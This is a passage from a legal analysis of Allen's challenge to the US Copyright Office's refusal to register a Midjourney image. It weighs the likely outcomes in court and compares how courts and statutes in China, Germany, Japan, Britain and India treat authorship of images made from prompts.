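A ruling by Judge Martínez would bind only Allen and the Office, though other judges could adopt his reasoning. After a final judgment, the losing side would have sixty days to appeal to the Tenth Circuit, which would review the Board's decision without deferring to his view. The appeals judges would probably not consider arguments that Allen had left out of his motion, just as the D.C. Circuit refused to hear several arguments that Munro first raised on appeal.

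### If the Office wins on authorship

The Board's refusal would then stand, and Allen would get no certificate for the whole picture. He could still file a new application for his edits. The Office would keep asking people to exclude images that came straight from prompts, and for the first time a court decision would support that practice.

The judge could reach this result in two ways. He might hold that the Copyright Act requires an author to determine the expression in a work and that Allen's prompts did not do so. That would give other courts a legal rule to consider. Or he might hold only that the Board's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence it had. Because Allen withheld his prompts, the second ruling would have little bearing on an applicant who disclosed them, and perhaps none on one who used a later version of Midjourney.

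Allen would probably appeal. If the Tenth Circuit upheld the legal rule, applicants in Colorado and the neighbouring states in the circuit would have to persuade the Supreme Court or Congress to change it.

### If the Office wins on the disclaimer alone

The Office could also win without a full ruling on how much prompting makes a person an author. If the judge credited Allen with the general scene but not with the details, Allen would have had something to exclude from his copyright claim.

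A cautious judge might like this approach, but it does not avoid the question of authorship completely. He would still have to conclude that features such as the folds of the dresses were not Allen's, and for that he would need some idea of what would have made them his. The Board also treated the entire Midjourney image as machine-made instead of dividing it this way, so Allen could object that the judge was upholding the refusal for a reason the Board never gave.

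Allen could then apply again, this time claiming the composition and excluding the details. The Office would probably refuse, because it believes prompts alone do not provide enough control, and the dispute would start over. Other applicants would learn that they must disclose generated material, but not whether detailed prompts could give them any rights in it. If Allen appealed and lost on the same narrow ground, the Tenth Circuit's decision would be binding on disclaimers but leave the question about prompts open.

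### If Allen wins and the test falls

Allen's best result would be a ruling that the Copyright Act requires less control than the Office demands, and that he exercised enough. He should then receive a certificate for the whole picture, either because the judge ordered it or because the Office reconsidered. Anyone he later sued for copying the picture could still dispute his authorship, because the judgment would not bind people who were not parties to this case. But they would have to overcome the presumption that comes with a certificate.

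The judge would set aside only the one refusal, leaving the Office's manual and its March 2023 guidance in place. Under *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), people who were not parties to a case generally cannot hold the government to a point it lost there, so the Office could keep applying its test to other applicants while it appealed. That would be awkward, because the same office examines applications from the whole country.

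The government would very probably appeal, and it could ask the court to suspend the ruling in the meantime. If the Tenth Circuit agreed with Allen, the Office would struggle to maintain its test. Applicants it refuses can generally sue in the district where they live, so those in the circuit's six states could rely on the decision. The Office would then have to use different tests for different states, change its policy everywhere or take the case to the Supreme Court.

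### If the Office has to reconsider

The judge might instead find that the Board did not explain itself well enough. He could ask it to say how much control is sufficient, or why Allen's repeated revisions gave him less than that. The Office would then have to decide again, but it could still refuse registration if it gave better reasons.

In 1989 the D.C. Circuit sent Atari's application to register the video game *Breakout* back to the Register, who refused it again. The court sent it back a second time in 1992. The three original decisions on Allen's application took almost a year, so another round could be slow.

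Reconsideration might still help both sides. The Office could apply the reasoning in its 2025 report, which it did not have in 2023, and ask again for the prompts. Allen could supply them now that he knows how their absence has hurt his claim. If he refused, the Board could say explicitly that he had failed to prove it.

An order returning the case to the Copyright Office would change little for other applicants for now. It would also be difficult to appeal immediately. Appeals courts generally don't consider such an order final, although they sometimes make an exception for the government because it could not appeal its own later decision. Allen would probably have to wait for a new refusal.

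This outcome seems less likely than a ruling on the merits. The Board explained at some length why it thought Midjourney had determined the expression. Allen mainly argues that this explanation is wrong, and the judge can decide that question directly.

### Suing a copier instead

A court could also reach the question without reviewing the Office's decision, because a refused applicant can still sue for infringement. Under section 411(a) of the Act, he must send the Register notice and a copy of his complaint. The Register then has sixty days to join the case on whether the work can be registered. The court can decide that question even if the Register does not join.

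Allen might do better in such a suit because the record rule would not apply. He could testify about the scene he had in mind, call an expert on Midjourney and show a jury how his prompts developed. The copier could also demand the prompts. A judge might limit who could see them, but Allen could hardly refuse to produce the main evidence of his authorship. As Battat points out, the court would then have to decide both what makes someone an author and whether Allen qualified.

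The exception in section 411(a) covers applicants who delivered their application "in proper form," and the Office told Allen in June 2023 that his was not, because it did not exclude anything from his claim. A copier could argue that Allen therefore has no right to sue. Allen would answer that he had nothing to exclude, and the judge could not decide whether the form was proper without first considering who the author was.

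Allen would also need a suitable defendant. The man in Australia may be beyond the reach of American copyright law, and a small seller on Etsy might simply take the picture down. Even a defendant who fought the case could win on another ground, such as fair use, without the court deciding authorship. Allen generally has three years to sue over an act of infringement. He knew about both copies by September 2024, so his time to sue over them will run out by September 2027.

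A loss before Judge Martínez could also prevent Allen from succeeding in a suit against a copier. If the judge interprets the Act for himself and rules that Allen is not the author of the Midjourney image, a copier whom Allen sues could probably stop him from arguing authorship again. If the judge holds only that the Office's decision was reasonable, Allen could argue that no court has yet decided whether it was correct.

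## How other countries treat images made from prompts

Courts in China and Germany have ruled differently on whether a person who writes prompts owns the resulting picture. Britain and India have statutes that specify who the author of a computer-generated work is, which the U.S. Copyright Act does not. None of these decisions or statutes binds a U.S. court, and Judge Martínez may not mention them. They still help in assessing Allen's case, because several of the people who claimed copyright abroad disclosed their prompts, while Allen withheld his.

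### Two Chinese rulings for the user

The best-known decision in favour of a prompt writer is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v Liu* (2023). Li made a picture of a woman with Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and posted it on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Liu used the picture to illustrate an online article. Li sued, alleging that Liu had not asked permission and had cropped out Li's watermark. Li sought an apology and 5,000 yuan.

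According to the legal website China Justice Observer, Li got a first image by entering prompts and adjusting the settings, then refined it by adding prompts and changing the settings again. The court held that this process reflected Li's aesthetic choices and personal judgment, so the picture was original and Li was its author. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the reasoning more narrowly, saying that Li had determined "certain details" of the image through the prompts.

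On either account, this test is easier than the one the Office applies to Allen, because Li did not have to show that the prompts determined most of the picture's appearance. Allen says he worked similarly, revising his prompts after studying each result. But Li apparently refined an existing image, whereas a new prompt in Allen's version of Midjourney normally produced a new picture.

A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, became the second in China to protect an AI-generated image, in a dispute over a picture known as the "half heart." Its reasoning was similar to the first court's, according to *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The UK government describes what appears to be the same case, in which the plaintiff had edited the generated image with other software and two businesses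 had to pay compensation for using the picture without permission. The plaintiff's editing resembles Allen's use of Photoshop, but it is unclear how much the editing contributed to the result.

### Three Chinese claimants who lost

A court in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, was the first in China to refuse protection for AI-generated pictures, according to the blog China Law Insight. In *Feng v. Dongshan*, decided on March 19, 2025, the plaintiff had used Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), another post on Technology's Legal Edge, reports that Feng published the pictures with the prompt, which described a "children's chair with jelly texture" in the shape of a cute pink butterfly, with a glass texture and a light background.

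The court found too little human creative input in the pictures. The news site PYMNTS reports that the court also relied on the software's randomness and on Feng's inability to reproduce the pictures exactly with identical prompts. Reproducibility is a poor test of authorship, since few painters could repeat a picture exactly, but reproducing the pictures might have helped Feng show which features came from her prompt.

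Feng's prompt was also very short. It named a subject, some materials and a background but did not specify the chair's form. Feng's case is therefore a clearer example of an unprotected idea than Allen's, unless Allen's prompts were just as general.

The Beijing Internet Court later ruled against a plaintiff named Zhou, which is more of a problem for Allen. Zhou had no records of how the software generated the picture and tried to recreate the process during the lawsuit. The court rejected this "after-the-fact simulation," according to the National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. Zhou had used a software function that describes an existing picture in words, so the recreated text was not the original prompt.

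The same court had earlier decided for Li, and Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright* notes that it still thought an AI user could own a picture. But the user must explain the creative thinking, the commands and the choices among results, and support that explanation with evidence. Allen gave the Office an explanation without the commands. If he still has his prompts, he could fix that more easily than Zhou could. An expert's rerun of those prompts would also differ from what the court rejected, because it would start from the original text.

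In November 2025 a district court in Shanghai considered whether copyright protects the prompts themselves. A visual art company had written six sets of prompts for Midjourney and sued two defendants for using them to make similar pictures. TechNode's *AI prompts found not copyrightable in a court case in China* (2025) reports that the court dismissed the claims because the prompts were abstract ideas and instructions.

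The ruling sounds like the Office's argument against Allen, but it was about whether the prompts themselves were protected, not who owned a picture. A list of instructions could be too plain to protect as writing even if a long series of adjustments gave the resulting image its form. The ruling would matter more to Allen if he had accepted the examiner's suggestion that he might register his prompts on their own.

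### The Munich logos

The most detailed foreign analysis of prompts is in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a decision of AG München, the local court in Munich. The plaintiff had generated three logos and put them on his website, and an acquaintance copied them. The two men had argued about whether AI images could have copyright, and the court suspected that the lawsuit was partly motivated by academic interest. It decided the case anyway because the men also disagreed about the actual use of the logos.

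The plaintiff gave the court his prompts for all three images. He compared himself to a sculptor who chips at a stone, checks the result against the idea in his mind and corrects it. Allen makes a similar argument about his revisions.

The court applied European Union law, under which a work must reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. It accepted that prompting could meet this standard, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output. None of the logos qualified:

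| Logo | What the plaintiff did | Why the court refused protection |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop with a floating law book | Wrote a two-line description asking for something simple but unusual | It found no creative decision that could have shaped the result |
| An envelope in front of a columned building | Wrote and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters | Most of it was general, and it left the choice of elements to the AI |
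| A handshake with a ringing bell | Chose one of four results, then asked for a series of changes | The changes mostly corrected mistakes or left the design to the AI |

The envelope logo shows why a prompt's length proves little about authorship. The plaintiff asked for an "original, abstract logo" and let the software choose among waves, rays, circles and other shapes. He specified deep navy as a colour and added "others if you deem them a good fit." The court compared the prompt to a written order for a human designer, as the Copyright Office does. It gave no weight to the time he had spent.

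The handshake is a harder case. The plaintiff specified which hand should have darker skin and which should come out of a suit sleeve, then asked for one hand to look more feminine and the bell to look "more artistic." The court thought these requests only slightly influenced features the AI had already shaped. This seems a little strict about the hands, because contrasting the skin colours to represent diversity was at least a choice about the picture's content. But a request to make a bell more artistic leaves nearly all the artistic decisions to the software.

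Unlike Allen, the plaintiff in the Munich case could ask for changes to an existing picture. The US Copyright Office has left open whether people who use newer tools of this kind might be authors. The Munich decision suggests that using such a tool will not make them authors if their requests are open-ended.

A local court's ruling does not settle the law for Germany or the European Union. A higher court could decide that requiring the user's creativity to "dominate" the output is too strict, particularly when a person and a program both contributed a good deal to the picture.

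### A police referral in Japan

On November 20, 2025, police in Chiba, near Tokyo, referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly copying AI-generated images to use as book covers. The OECD's *First Copyright Violation Case Involving AI-Generated Images in Japan* (2025) records that the authorities considered the images protected by copyright. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2026* (2026), the person who made them with Stable Diffusion reported giving detailed instructions and entering more than 20,000 prompts.

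That is about 32 times Allen's figure, but the higher number is better evidence only if the prompts influenced the result. It is unclear from the reports whether the police checked the prompts against the pictures. The case offers Allen little support because a referral only passes a suspected offence to prosecutors and is not a court's finding that the images were protected by copyright.

### Britain's rule for computer-generated works

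British law has had a rule for computer-generated works since 1988. It applies to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts 50 years from creation, which is shorter than the term for works with a human author.

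When a computer generates a work without a human author, British law treats the person who arranged for it to be made as the author. The UK government thinks that with a general-purpose AI system, this will usually be whoever entered the prompt. In Britain, Allen could therefore claim to be the ordinary author of his picture, as he does in Colorado, and if that failed, argue that he had arranged for Midjourney to make it. The second argument would avoid the "black hole" he complains about, because the law would name an author even though no human had created the expression.

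However, the rule covers only original works, and British courts now define originality as the author's own intellectual creation, reflecting a "personal touch." It is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that definition. The government doubts that a court would treat the rule as meaningless, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect, but acknowledges that there is no case law on how to resolve the contradiction. In Britain, Allen would have a good chance of satisfying the wording of the rule, but it is uncertain whether his image would count as original.

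In March 2026 the British government proposed removing this protection for computer-generated works while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI assistance. Ministers in 1988 had wanted to encourage investment in AI when computer-generated works were expensive to produce, but the government now doubts that anyone needs the incentive. In its online survey, 78% of those who answered the question about the rule opposed keeping it. Repeal would affect pictures more than music, because a separate right protects sound recordings even if no one was creative in making them.

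The proposal has not yet become law, and the government set no timetable, according to Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright and artificial intelligence*. In October, a parliamentary committee chair was still asking which minister was responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The chair's letter does not mention section 9(3), but it suggests that repeal is not imminent.

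### India and Stephen Thaler's picture

Indian law similarly treats "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated picture. Thaler applied in India to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which U.S. courts had also considered. He named an AI system called DABUS as the author, although his American application had credited a program he called the Creativity Machine. Ryan Abbott, who is also Allen's lawyer, represented him.

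In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), issued on August 31, the Registrar of Copyrights considered separately whether the picture was original and who its author was, two questions that the U.S. dispute tends to combine. The Registrar found enough creativity in the arrangement of forms and colours, and no sign that the picture copied an earlier one. For originality, the Registrar did not require a person to have chosen each element of the final image by hand.

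The Registrar then held that Thaler himself had caused the picture to be created, because he had built and configured the system, trained it on his own photographs and on texts he had selected, written descriptions linking the two, and started the process. He had not used a text prompt. The Registrar still rejected the application because Thaler would not replace DABUS with his own name on it. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that Thaler has appealed and that the next hearing is in March 2027.

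Allen names himself as the author, so he would avoid the mistake that defeated Thaler. He also had the direct connection to the picture that the Registrar required. He would have a better claim than the company that built Midjourney, because owning or designing a system does not by itself make someone the author of everything it produces. But Thaler supplied the photographs and configured the software, and Allen did neither. Patel (2026) observes in *India opens copyright door to AI works, rejects AI authors* that the Registrar's order leaves open how much human involvement authorship needs.

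The Registrar also quoted the U.S. Supreme Court's 1884 photography decision on the "effective cause" of a work. Allen could find the quotation encouraging, but the Registrar wrote that the conclusion rested only on the Indian statute. The U.S. Act has no provision that makes someone the author of a work for causing a computer to create it.

### Where Allen's evidence would stand

The courts in China and Germany looked for evidence linking the person's choices to the picture but differed over how much influence those choices needed to have.

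| Evidence | How foreign tribunals treated it | What Allen has |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompts | Beijing credited Li with certain details, while Munich found 1,700 characters too general | A list of categories without the wording |
| Repeated adjustment | It helped Li, but Munich discounted corrections and open-ended requests | At least 624 rounds, without a record of each change |
| Choosing a result | Beijing counted it as part of Li's process, but Munich held that it was not enough alone | One picture kept from at least 2,496 |
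| Later editing | It was part of the work in what appears to be the Changshu case | Photoshop repairs that he described to the Office |
| Original records | Beijing rejected Zhou's claim without them | The two images, but no prompts |

Allen's account would probably be strongest under *Li v Liu*, because the court gave weight to a series of aesthetic choices without requiring the user to determine everything. But under the same court's later ruling against Zhou, Allen would need to produce his prompts. He might still lose if they were as brief as Feng's.

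Allen would have more difficulty in the Munich court. Even a complete set of his prompts would help only if they contained creative decisions that dominated the picture. The categories he gave the Copyright Office are much like the general instructions that the court rejected, and his Photoshop repairs changed too little of the image to make up for this.

Britain and India would be more favourable to Allen because their statutes treat the person who arranged or caused the creation of the work as its author. He could prove that he entered prompts and chose the result without revealing the exact wording of the prompts, though a British court might still ask to see them to decide whether the picture was original.

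Disclosing prompts can hurt a claimant's case. The Munich court quoted the plaintiff's prompts to explain why he had lost. But Allen has to prove his case, and the Beijing court's decision against Zhou shows that a judge may give little weight to a creative process that the claimant can only describe afterwards.
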